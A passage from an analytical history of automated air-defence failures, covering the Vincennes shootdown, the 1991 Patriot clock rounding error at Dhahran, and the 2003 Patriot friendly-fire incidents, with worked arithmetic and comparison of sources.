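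Fogarty wrote that the tracks had not been mixed up, because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at once. This does not answer Dotterway, whose argument concerns the number 4474. Rogers maintained that Fogarty's team had been briefed on the number change. In 1992 Roberts was more cautious than her student Dotterway and thought the truth might never be known, though the two later published a joint article, "The Vincennes Incident: Another Player on the Stage?" (Roberts and Dotterway 1995).

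The old number may have led the crew to think the aircraft was descending, but it can hardly explain why they kept reporting a descent in the final half-minute. Even so, a computer that changes a contact's number during a battle without alerting anyone is dangerous. *Machine Failing* reports that Roberts said in 2023 that such risks were well known at the time of the shootdown.

### The missing rate-of-climb indicator

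An operator who selected a track saw its current height as a number, with nothing to show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, he had to remember an earlier reading and compare it with the current one. To find the rate, he also had to know the time between the readings. The table shows this calculation for four of the airliner's recorded positions, taken at two-mile intervals. The airliner was flying almost straight at the ship at about 380 knots, so it covered two miles in roughly 19 seconds.

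| Range (miles) | Height (feet) | Change (feet) | Approximate rate (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11,230 | | |
| 14 | 12,000 | +770 | +2,400 |
| 12 | 12,370 | +370 | +1,200 |
| 10 | 12,950 | +580 | +1,800 |

In the second row, the height rises by 12,000 − 11,230 = 770 feet in 19 seconds, which is about 2,400 feet per minute (770 × 60 ÷ 19). The arithmetic is simple, but an operator on the Vincennes had to do it while the ship heeled over, several people talked in his earphones, and the range on the same small display fell as the height rose.

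Crist wrote that a quick look at the display would have shown Lustig that the aircraft was climbing. One look would have shown him only its altitude, about 12,000 feet, and he would have needed a second look to see whether it was climbing or descending. Still, the first look might have made him doubt what he was hearing.

In the mid-1970s, more than a decade before the shootdown, an engineer argued that the Aegis display should include the rate of change of altitude. Matt Jaffe worked on Aegis at RCA, the company that built it, and had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. *Machine Failing* quotes him as saying, "I wound up literally screaming at my boss."

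Jaffe acknowledged that his managers had some valid reasons for refusing. The display had little room, and another figure might overload the operator. The managers also objected that a rate calculated from radar readings could show a climbing aircraft as descending. A radar works out height from the angle of its beam, and the beam is wide enough to blur that angle. At 20 miles, an error of a tenth of a degree changes the measured height by about 210 feet. Two such errors in opposite directions would create a false change of about 420 feet between readings, more than the airliner actually gained between 14 and 12 miles.

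That objection was weaker on 3 July 1988, because the heights on the consoles came from the airliner's own Mode C replies. The designers could not count on such replies, since an attacker might not send any. But they could have displayed the rate of climb or descent only when the height data were good enough.

Jaffe's supervisor also claimed that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Jaffe blamed the way RCA consulted the Navy. The company sent a specification, and naval officers came back for a single meeting of a few hours. They were senior members of the project team who had not operated such systems. Jaffe was speaking almost fifty years after the argument, knowing how it had turned out, so he may have remembered it as more clear-cut than it was. The display certainly lacked the indicator, however, and Crowe recommended a similar one in 1988.

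### How the Navy had tested Aegis

Realistic tests might have revealed that tired or frightened operators misread altitude. *Weapons Testing* (1988) is a General Accounting Office audit of six systems, including the version of Aegis for a new class of destroyer. The auditors concluded that the tests were inadequate for judging how the systems would perform in combat, and that the results tended to be too favourable. They also found that Pentagon reports to Congress had made both the testing and the weapons look better than the facts justified.

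*Machine Failing* describes how Aegis was tested. Some testing took place on land at RCA's site in Moorestown, New Jersey, where crews could not fire missiles and used a version of the system that differed from the one at sea. On the test ranges, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell that an attack was about to begin when other aircraft left. Crews in such tests hardly need to judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

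In testimony that September, GAO added that the tests had not adequately simulated the stress of combat. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* quoted Denny Smith, one of the four members of Congress who had requested the audit, as saying that crews had "never been stressed realistically". The audit shows that the Navy had little evidence of how an Aegis crew would cope with ambiguous contacts under pressure, though it does not show that a harder test would have exposed this particular mistake.

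Richard Pew, testifying to Congress for the American Psychological Association later in 1988, traced the problem to an even earlier stage, the system's initial design. He said engineers decide what to automate when they define a system's basic architecture, before anyone has properly analysed how people will perform with it. He asked for better ways to do that analysis at the concept stage. His testimony is compatible with the stress explanation, because people are most likely to make mistakes with a display that demands mental arithmetic when they are under stress.

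### The captain and his orders

Other critics thought the debate about displays missed the main point, that Vincennes should not have been in a gunfight at all. In "Sea of Lies", published in July 1992, Newsweek correspondent John Barry and retired Marine officer Roger Charles described an overeager captain, panicked crewmen and a cover-up. Officers and sailors they interviewed had called the ship a "Robo-cruiser" looking for trouble. They also reported that Fogarty's team had never interviewed some important witnesses, including the surface warfare commander in Bahrain. They still attributed the false descent to scenario fulfillment.

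Their sources also said that the tactical officer in the combat information center was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen.

David Evans, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 1993, argued that Rogers's aggressive pursuit of the gunboats had helped create the shortage of time. Evans also challenged one of Rogers's reasons for firing, that the aircraft had not answered warnings. He cited the Navy's later report to the International Civil Aviation Organization, which acknowledged that only one warning had clearly been meant for the airliner. USS Sides sent that warning 40 seconds before Vincennes fired.

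The political scientist Scott Sagan put more weight on the rules of engagement, calling "hair trigger" rules a "permissive cause" of the shootdown. The rules had already loosened after the attack on USS Stark. After the fighting of 18 April 1988, President Reagan also allowed ships to engage Iranian warships that were attacking neutral merchant vessels, according to the Navy's chief historian (Cox 2018, in *The Fog of War*). The change after the Stark attack is more relevant to the shootdown, because Rogers fired at the airliner in self-defence. Reagan's order made clashes with Iranian boats more likely, although Rogers justified firing on them on the morning of the shootdown by citing the shots at his helicopter.

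These arguments explain why the ship was under pressure and why weak evidence was enough for it to fire. They do not explain why crew members reported that the aircraft was descending when their displays showed its altitude rising. Anyone who blames overeagerness must also explain why Rogers held fire at 20 miles, when his adviser wanted to shoot. But if Crowe was right that Rogers would have fired even with the correct altitude, the rules and the gunfight mattered more to the outcome than any fault in the display.

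### Research on decisions under stress

Fogarty called for research into combat stress, including a possible psychological profile for people who serve in ships like the Vincennes. The Office of Naval Research later funded the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which ran for most of the 1990s. Its psychologists gave naval teams simulated air-defence problems with ambiguous contacts and little time. Two of its leading researchers, Janis Cannon-Bowers and Eduardo Salas, collected the results in a 1998 book, *Making Decisions Under Stress*.

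One product was a method of team training, which the Navy adopted aboard ships. After each exercise, a crew reviewed how well its members had passed on information, spoken on the voice circuits, corrected one another's errors and taken the lead. Lustig's unchecked report and the overcrowded circuit on the Vincennes were failures in these skills.

The researchers also built a prototype display for commanders. It plotted a contact's height and range over time, so a climb appeared as a rising line, and it listed the evidence for and against the contact being hostile. In simulator trials, teams using it needed fewer messages to clarify the situation and picked out more of the critical contacts early.

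## The Patriot clock error at Dhahran in 1991

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, a calculation error in a Patriot computer at Dhahran, on the Gulf coast of Saudi Arabia, kept a battery from tracking an Iraqi Scud missile, and the battery never fired. The computer itself produced the wrong figure, whereas on the Vincennes people misreported correct figures from the computer.

Scuds were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles. Iraq had lengthened the fuel tanks and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg, which doubled the range to about 600 km. The modified missile re-entered the atmosphere much faster than the original and typically broke up on the way down (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, 1999).

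The US Department of Defense's *Iraq's Use of Scuds During Operation Desert Storm* puts the attack at 8:32 p.m. The Scud broke up, and its warhead hit a warehouse in the suburb of Al Khobar that the Army was using as a barracks. It killed 28 soldiers and injured about 100. Thirteen of the dead came from one Army Reserve unit, the 14th Quartermaster Detachment, according to Kozaryn's *Scud Alert* (2001). Most Scuds did far less harm. *Casualties and Damage from Scud Attacks in the 1991 Gulf War* (Lewis, Fetter and Gronlund, 1993) cites the barracks as an example of how much depended on chance, since moving one impact by tens of metres could have changed the casualty figures dramatically.

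Two Patriot batteries were in range, but one was out of action. The other, Alpha Battery, had been running for more than 100 hours without a restart. Major Larry Hollars, who commanded its battalion, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base. He saw that Alpha's radar was not tracking it, according to The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991).

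Officials did not mention software in their first explanations. Deseret News' *Scud Kills 28 American GIs, Wounds 100* reported the allied command's statement that there had been no need to fire because the Scud had broken up in flight. A senior officer said the missile had been tumbling and so fell outside the system's criteria for attack. Army investigators later concluded that a software fault was the most likely cause, but thought nobody would ever know for certain. The General Accounting Office (GAO) was more confident in that explanation, having examined the relevant programs and machine instructions itself.

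### The radar's search window

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes how the system tracked a missile. The radar first searched its whole beam. When it detected something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would be next. The radar then processed echoes only from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the object was there, the computer confirmed it as a Scud and the system could engage it. If the computer put the gate in the wrong place, the system discarded the missile's echoes.

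The computer needed the time in seconds to make the prediction. Its clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so after one hour it read 36,000. This count was exact, but the software introduced an error when it multiplied the count by one tenth to convert it to seconds.

A computer stores fractions as sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. One tenth is 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/256 + 1/512 and further terms without end, just as one third has no end in decimals. The Patriot's registers, the small stores in which it did arithmetic, held only 24 bits. That left 23 binary digits after the point:

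0.00011001100110011001100

This equals 838,860 ÷ 8,388,608, or about 0.0999999046. It is too small by about 0.0000000954, which is one part in 2²⁰ of the correct value, or roughly one in a million. After 100 hours the clock had counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, so the converted time was short by

3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.3433 seconds.

At the speed stated in GAO's text, 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), a Scud travels about 560 metres in a third of a second. The table gives GAO's figures for the shift in the range gate, followed by the shift recalculated at that speed.

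| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift published by GAO (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 414 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 575 |

The two columns disagree because GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second (687 ÷ 0.3433), which is more realistic than its stated 3,750 miles per hour. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, put a Scud at 2,000 to 2,200 metres per second at the heights where Patriots usually tried to intercept. GAO's stated speed looks like a round conversion of "Mach 5". The last row of GAO's table also contains a slip, as the calculated time ends in .6667 seconds but should end in .6567 to match the stated error.

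Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion. Army officials told GAO that Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours, and since the shift grows in proportion to running time, it would reach 50 per cent after 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. This limit does not depend on an estimate of the Scud's speed. A recalculation by Florida State University puts the limit at about 24 hours because it keeps GAO's 137 metres but uses the slower speed. At the rate in the Israeli data, Alpha Battery's gate had shifted by 250 per cent.

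### Why the error did not cancel

This explanation is incomplete. To predict a missile's position, the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses. If both times are short by the same third of a second, subtracting one from the other removes that error. The remaining error is one part in a million of the interval, which would move the gate by about two millimetres for pulses a second apart.

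Robert Skeel, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, noticed the problem and made inquiries. His *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) traces it to an earlier improvement. The program was about 20 years old and written in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. When the Army adapted it to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a routine that converted clock time more accurately. About half a dozen places in the program needed the new routine, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

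Here is the effect on two pulses exactly one second apart, after 100 hours:

| Conversion used | Earlier pulse (seconds) | Later pulse (seconds) | Calculated interval (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old routine for both | 359,999.6567 | 360,000.6567 | 1.0000 |
| New routine for both | 360,000.0000 | 360,001.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Old for the earlier, new for the later | 359,999.6567 | 360,001.0000 | 1.3433 |

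In that second a Scud would travel about 2,000 metres, but the computer would look for it 2,687 metres along its path.

Skeel does not name his informants, and GAO's report does not mention the half-finished change. But his account explains something that GAO's does not, and his arithmetic reproduces GAO's error figures. If he is right, the original program was safer in this respect than the improved one because the same small error occurred throughout it.

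### What the developers had assumed

The Army had designed Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. Batteries were supposed to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. Under those conditions the clock error would hardly have mattered. After four hours it is 0.014 seconds, and an aircraft at 1,500 miles per hour flies about nine metres in that time.

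In the Gulf, the batteries stayed in fixed positions, guarding cities and bases around the clock against missiles three times as fast. Army officials still assumed that crews ran them for less than eight hours at a stretch. *Moths to the Flame*, a popular book on computing, gives the intended limit as 14 hours, when the gate would have shifted by 35 per cent but could still have held the target.

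Crews had little way to discover the fault. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the fault was discovered.

### Two weeks of warning

On 11 February the Patriot Project Office, the Army office in Huntsville, Alabama, that managed the software, received the Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Its officials thought the Israeli case was unusual, but they confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction. They released it in a new version of the software on 16 February.

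Officials at the Patriot project office did not calculate how long a battery could run before it became useless, although the Israeli figures were enough to do so. On 21 February the office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and telling them that a software change was coming. It did not specify how long was too long. Officials told GAO they had presumed that no crew would run a battery long enough to lose targets, so they saw no need for more detail.

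The Seattle Times, drawing on Army documents obtained by the Associated Press, reported in August 1991 that no alert had gone to crews. GAO's later account of the 21 February message is more specific, but the message was so vague that a crew could easily have read it without changing anything. The two sources also differ on when the new software arrived. The newspaper reported that the tape reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February, while GAO reported that it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Both can be true if the tape spent two days in transit inside the country. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging wartime air and ground transport.

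Alpha Battery could have cleared the error without the tape by turning the system off and on, which reset the clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. Installing new software meant shutting down for at least an hour or two. To have run for 100 hours by 8:32 pm on 25 February, the battery must have started no later than the afternoon of 21 February, the day of the message. It passed the 20-hour limit around midday on the 22nd and kept running for more than three days after that. Iraq fired two Scuds towards Dhahran in that period, early on 23 February. One flew harmlessly wide and the other broke up in flight, so a failure to engage them would not have stood out.

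*Machine Failing* blames the accident on a disconnect between Army users and the software contractor, Raytheon, and argues that a better Army organisation could not have prevented it. Blaming the disconnect is reasonable, since closer contact with crews would have corrected the assumption about running times. The claim about Army organisation is hard to accept, because the Army's own Project Office had the data two weeks ahead, and an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the gate on target. Slow waterfall development also only partly explains the accident, because the office revised the software six times during the conflict. If Skeel is right, one of the changes made to adapt Patriot to ballistic missiles had turned a negligible rounding error into a dangerous one.

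### Would a Patriot have stopped the Scud?

With a working clock, Alpha Battery could have fired, but its chance of destroying the warhead has to be estimated from Patriot's performance against other Scuds. The Army lowered its estimate of Patriot's overall success rate from 96 per cent in March 1991 to 69 per cent that May and 59 per cent in April 1992. The last figure combined about 70 per cent in Saudi Arabia with 40 per cent in Israel, and it counted as successes Scuds that Patriots had supposedly diverted without destroying the warhead.

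The early figures relied partly on the Patriot computer's record of probable kills, which was misleading. A Patriot missile was meant to explode within a few metres of its target and spray it with fragments. The computer recorded a probable kill when the missile exploded roughly where predicted, even though the fuse could go off at up to six times the required distance. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* found that at least 45 per cent of the 158 Patriots fired had gone after debris or false targets. The Army also relied on reports from crews. Hildreth (1992), in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, cited the mistaken memories of the Vincennes crew as a reason to distrust such reports.

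GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) examined the Army's best cases and found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, in only about 9 per cent of engagements. The true rate could be higher, because this figure counts only well-documented successes. Lewis and Postol studied news footage of 33 interception attempts and found no unambiguous case of a destroyed warhead.

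Patriot's defenders replied that television records only 30 frames a second. A Scud moves tens of metres between frames, so even a well-timed explosion will appear to be behind it. But Lewis and Postol counted an attempt as a clear miss only if the gap was at least about three times the distance the Scud moved between frames, and the average gap was about ten times that distance. Sullivan and the other members of the panel that the American Physical Society appointed to review the dispute found the technical objections to the video analysis "largely wanting". Patriot's supporters still maintained in their *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the critics' criteria virtually guaranteed a verdict of failure.

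The defenders also pointed to the low death toll in Israel, where Scuds directly killed two people. Lewis and colleagues checked this argument by comparing the attacks with German V-2 attacks on London. After adjusting for warhead size, population density and the warning Israelis received, they expected about 21 deaths from the roughly 13 warheads that exploded in Israeli cities. Reinforced concrete buildings, which rarely collapse, could reduce that to about three even without Patriot.

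The Army's figure for Saudi Arabia would make a successful interception at Dhahran likely, but independent evidence suggests the chances were poor. The Scud's break-up would have made the shot harder, since Patriot had trouble telling a warhead from the debris around it. The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but it is much less certain that firing would have saved the 28 soldiers. During the war, though, the public and many officials believed that Patriot was stopping almost every Scud, and that reputation later encouraged the Army to rely on the system's automatic mode.

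## The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003

Patriot batteries returned to the Gulf in March 2003, when American, British and other forces invaded Iraq. Their main task was again to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, and no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. But Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 attacked a Patriot battery.

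The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units in the war and 22 from four allied nations. Some units used the older PAC-2 interceptor missile and others the new PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it. In 30 days Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending. The crews engaged all nine, and the board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Over the same period coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

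Patriot crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crew that shot down the Tornado was using this permission.

### The Tornado and the anti-radiation missile criteria

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit Tornado ZG710 at 17,938 feet, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams instantly. They were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq and had just started their descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, which had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses.

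The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query to the track, got no reply, and fired.

Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and ZG710 met them as it began to descend towards the airfield. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Tighter criteria carry some risk, since a country may have a missile that nobody knows about, but broad criteria are also dangerous where many friendly jets are coming in to land.

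The crew's IFF query was a weaker check than it looks. Missiles carry no transponder, so a crew would expect no reply from a real one. The software had also already used the lack of a reply in its classification, so the crew learned little from it that they did not already know from the symbol.

The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 IFF worked when ground staff tested it before engine start. A British Rapier missile unit, which regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft, logged no fault. Yet the board found no firm evidence that ZG710 had responded to any IFF query during the mission. The navigator had checked the switches at the proper times, and the board concluded that he had not turned the system off, accidentally or deliberately. The most likely cause was a power supply failure. Some such failures produced no cockpit warning, so the crew probably did not know that their IFF was not working.

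This finding matters for the airmen's reputation. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who had travelled with another Patriot battery, wrote in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that the first reports to reach that battery blamed the dead crew. Later news stories said the crew had failed to switch on their IFF.

There were procedures for returning to Kuwait with a broken transponder, but a crew could follow them only if they knew it was broken. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

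All coalition aircraft in Iraq used a second, unencrypted code, Mode 1. The Patriot battery could not use it because nobody had loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor that made the accident more likely. But if the power failure in the Tornado disabled its whole transponder, the aircraft would not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

The codes were probably missing because the battery had poor communications. Its own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached its battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery that had voice and data links. The crew therefore lacked a wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought that a better one would have made them more likely to recognise ZG710 as a friendly aircraft with a transponder that was not working. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly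 Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), McCarthy (2013) wrote that the battery relied on a single source of identification, Mode 4, which failed.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The board found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The aircraft matched a missile only while it was descending towards the battery, which it could not do for long. But a crew facing a real missile would lose part of its only chance to shoot by waiting, and the published summary does not give the delay needed for reclassification. The board did not fault the crew for firing early. They had followed the rules of engagement and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

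The Tornado had also followed its procedures, flying at the published speed and height for a return to the base. The people who wrote those procedures had not properly considered where the Patriot batteries were or what airspace their missiles covered. If they had, the board said, ZG710 might have taken another route.

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the Patriot side. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That explanation is true but incomplete. The RAF board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but the Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises before the war. Because transponders fail, a battery that treats a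 silent, descending aircraft as a missile will eventually misidentify a friendly one.

The head of RAF Strike Command added three recommendations to the board's 12. He wanted a control authority to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off, and the Tornado's cockpit warning to come on for every type of IFF failure. He also recommended reviewing operational doctrine to improve airspace coordination and liaison between the different forces at the air operations centre.

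### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at the battery. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, a Central Command spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. An unnamed defence official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

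The pilot was flying an F-16CJ, a version built to attack air defence radars. Stars and Stripes' *Army stands behind Patriot missile system as critics question its value* reports that warning indicators showed a missile system was about to engage him. He apparently did not know whose system it was. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, guessed soon afterwards that the pilot might have mistaken the radar for an Iraqi one. The Defense Science Board later described the target as a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

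It is less certain that the battery was about to fire. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the battery had locked on to prepare for a launch, but Central Command confirmed only the lock. Patriot radars had locked on to other coalition aircraft without shooting at them. An article in the newsletter Trench Art, based largely on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, describes pilots trying to break a Patriot's lock by releasing chaff to confuse the radar, turning hard and calling the radar planes overhead. One F-16 pilot quoted in the article was not sorry about the damage, because that radar could no longer target him and other pilots.

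In this incident a person made the wrong identification based on a cockpit warning and had very little time. Mark Kitchens, the Central Command spokesman, said that everyone involved had "executed according to their training". He could not say whether an IFF failure had played a part, and he denied that the incident showed a fault in Patriot.

### False missiles over Kuwait

The third incident began with a problem that some Patriot crews had known about for weeks. Before the invasion, Riggs was in Kuwait with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery. He watched soldiers in its operations centre study the symbol of an incoming ballistic missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18.

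Friendly aircraft sometimes appeared on the battalion's displays as enemy missiles. More often, the missile symbols corresponded to nothing in the sky. Soldiers said they had never seen such tracks before coming to Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them for higher command, and the battalion's commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon's representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so the crews could not practise telling them from real ones.

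According to an Army report on early lessons from the war, which the Army put on a website by mistake, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. As with the clock error of 1991, users in one country had found a fault that crews elsewhere needed to know about.

### The order to bring launchers to ready

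After the Tornado shootdown, some commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but, as Hawley explains, had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer continued to detect and classify missiles, but it could not launch an interceptor until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying near Karbala in central Iraq, returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30, was in one of them. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command post, which designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected the track and concluded that it was itself the target. With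 each report, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

Riggs, who had left the second battery by then, reconstructed its account from unnamed Army sources. The track did not resemble the false ones the soldiers had seen. The display showed it as a missile that several batteries were tracking, launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the soldiers' position. Intelligence briefings had warned of chemical attacks in that area. An Army briefing from the war put the total warning time for a short-range Iraqi missile at 30 to 45 seconds.

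The tactical director at the command post then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which meant they would fire once the computer had classified a track as a missile and a launcher was able to fire. The computer had already classified a track as a missile, so when the order made the launchers ready, the first available one fired.

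In semi-automatic mode, the same words would have been harmless because someone would still have had to authorise the shot. Hawley says that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The standby arrangement encouraged this mistake because returning the launchers to ready sounds like a preparatory step, even though in automatic mode it was the decision to fire.

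The sources disagree about the order. In the Washington Post's account, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley and Riggs both describe an order about the launchers, and Riggs adds that two missiles then launched automatically. These accounts may describe the same event, with Central Command's summary reporting the order's effect but not its wording. If so, the summary omitted the most useful detail for anyone trying to prevent another accident, and made a misunderstanding about the machine's settings look like a deliberate decision to shoot.

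### What a longer look would have shown

Operators could open a display with more data about the track, including its speed, which would help distinguish a missile from an aircraft. Riggs's sources said the Patriot missiles had launched before anyone could check the data.

Alpha Battery, about 100 miles to the south, saw the track of White's fellow pilot change from an unknown contact to a second ballistic missile. Its officers had orders to launch, but they had time to hold fire and examine the flight data, and the aircraft survived. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its display at once. It had lost contact with the command post and had authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed that the tracks came from friendly aircraft.

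These accounts suggest that an alert crew with a little more time could have avoided the shootdown. They should be treated with some caution because they come from anonymous soldiers whose units were under investigation. Riggs is also inconsistent about the Tornado, saying in one place that it appeared on the radar as a cruise missile and in another that it appeared as a ballistic missile. Better evidence may not exist. According to his sources, none of the battalion's data recorders was working, 12 years after US commanders in the Gulf had declined to attach recorders to their Patriots. The Defense Science Board also said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

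### Postol's theory of ghost targets

Central Command concluded that the operators had mistaken the jet for a missile, but it did not explain how the radar could confuse an aircraft with something so much faster. Theodore Postol, a professor at MIT, was one of the two researchers who had studied the television footage of Patriot in 1991. In 2004 he proposed, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, that the batteries had been interfering with one another.

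A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If two Patriot radars of the same type, in the same operating mode, are tracking one aircraft, a pulse from the second radar can bounce off the aircraft and reach the first, which processes it as an echo of its own pulse. If this pulse arrives after the first radar's own echo, the first radar calculates the position of a second, false object farther away in the same direction. Some jammers deliberately create false targets in much the same way.

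Postol wrote the extra distance as

dL = c·dt + dR

where c is the speed of light, dt is the difference between the times at which the two pulses set out, and dR is the difference between the lengths of their paths. A radar halves the distance its pulse has travelled, because it expects the pulse to have gone out and back. The ghost therefore appears dL/2 beyond the aircraft. In Postol's example the second pulse arrives 0.1 milliseconds late. Radio waves cover 30 km in that time, so the ghost is 15 km farther away than the aircraft.

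The ghost is also higher than the aircraft, because the radar is looking upwards, and moves differently. The table gives an invented example in which an aircraft flies level at 9 km, directly away from the radar. It starts 10 km away, measured along the ground, and covers 2.5 km in ten seconds. The delay is constant and the ground is flat.

| | Aircraft | Ghost, 0.1 ms delay | Ghost, 0.3 ms delay |
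|---|---|---|---|
| Height at the start (km) | 9.0 | 19.0 | 39.1 |
| Height ten seconds later (km) | 9.0 | 17.8 | 35.3 |
| Distance covered (km) | 2.5 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

An aircraft in level flight thus produces a ghost that is high, fast and falling, roughly like a ballistic missile. But 3.7 km in ten seconds is only a little above the speed of sound, while Iraqi missiles flew at up to about three times that speed. In this simple case, an approaching aircraft would produce a rising ghost. The theory therefore depends on the right geometry as well as the right timing, and Postol said that ghosts would resemble missiles only at certain aircraft heights and distances between radars. He also had to estimate where the batteries were.

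He presents this as a guess in his title, but it has some support from inside the Army. Hawley, whose laboratory reviewed the shootdowns and had access to the inquiry documents, writes that the battery that shot down the F/A-18 fired at a false track, later attributed to electromagnetic interference between radars or from a radar. Hawley does not identify the source of the interference.

The operators' options depended on whether they were looking at a misclassified aircraft or a ghost. If the computer had put a missile symbol on the jet itself, the speed data would have revealed the mistake. If it was tracking a ghost, the data would have been for the ghost and might have looked convincing. Agreement between batteries would also have been weaker evidence than the operators thought, because radars that interfere with each other are not independent sources. Alpha Battery's experience suggests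 that the data could sometimes help, but it involved a different track.

Postol's theory is much less convincing for the Tornado. In Dawn's *Pentagon accused of cover up over downing of UK plane* (2004), he called "every one" of the claims in the Pentagon's inquiry into that shootdown false. But the RAF board, using the aircraft's own recorder, found that ZG710's real flight path met the anti-radiation missile criteria, so no ghost is needed to explain the match. Postol had also earlier favoured another explanation. In April 2003 he told the Los Angeles Times that the problem might lie in how Patriot interpreted IFF signals.

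### How the missile found the aircraft

A PAC-3 interceptor carries its own radar seeker, which it turns on as it nears the target's expected position. It could therefore hit an aircraft even if there was no ballistic missile. According to Hawley, White's F/A-18 was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time", and the seeker found it while searching for the ballistic missile.

Postol's theory would make this less of a coincidence. A ghost lies in the same direction as the aircraft that causes it, so an interceptor flying toward the ghost could pass close to the aircraft. Hawley does not make this connection, and the interceptor's path is not public.

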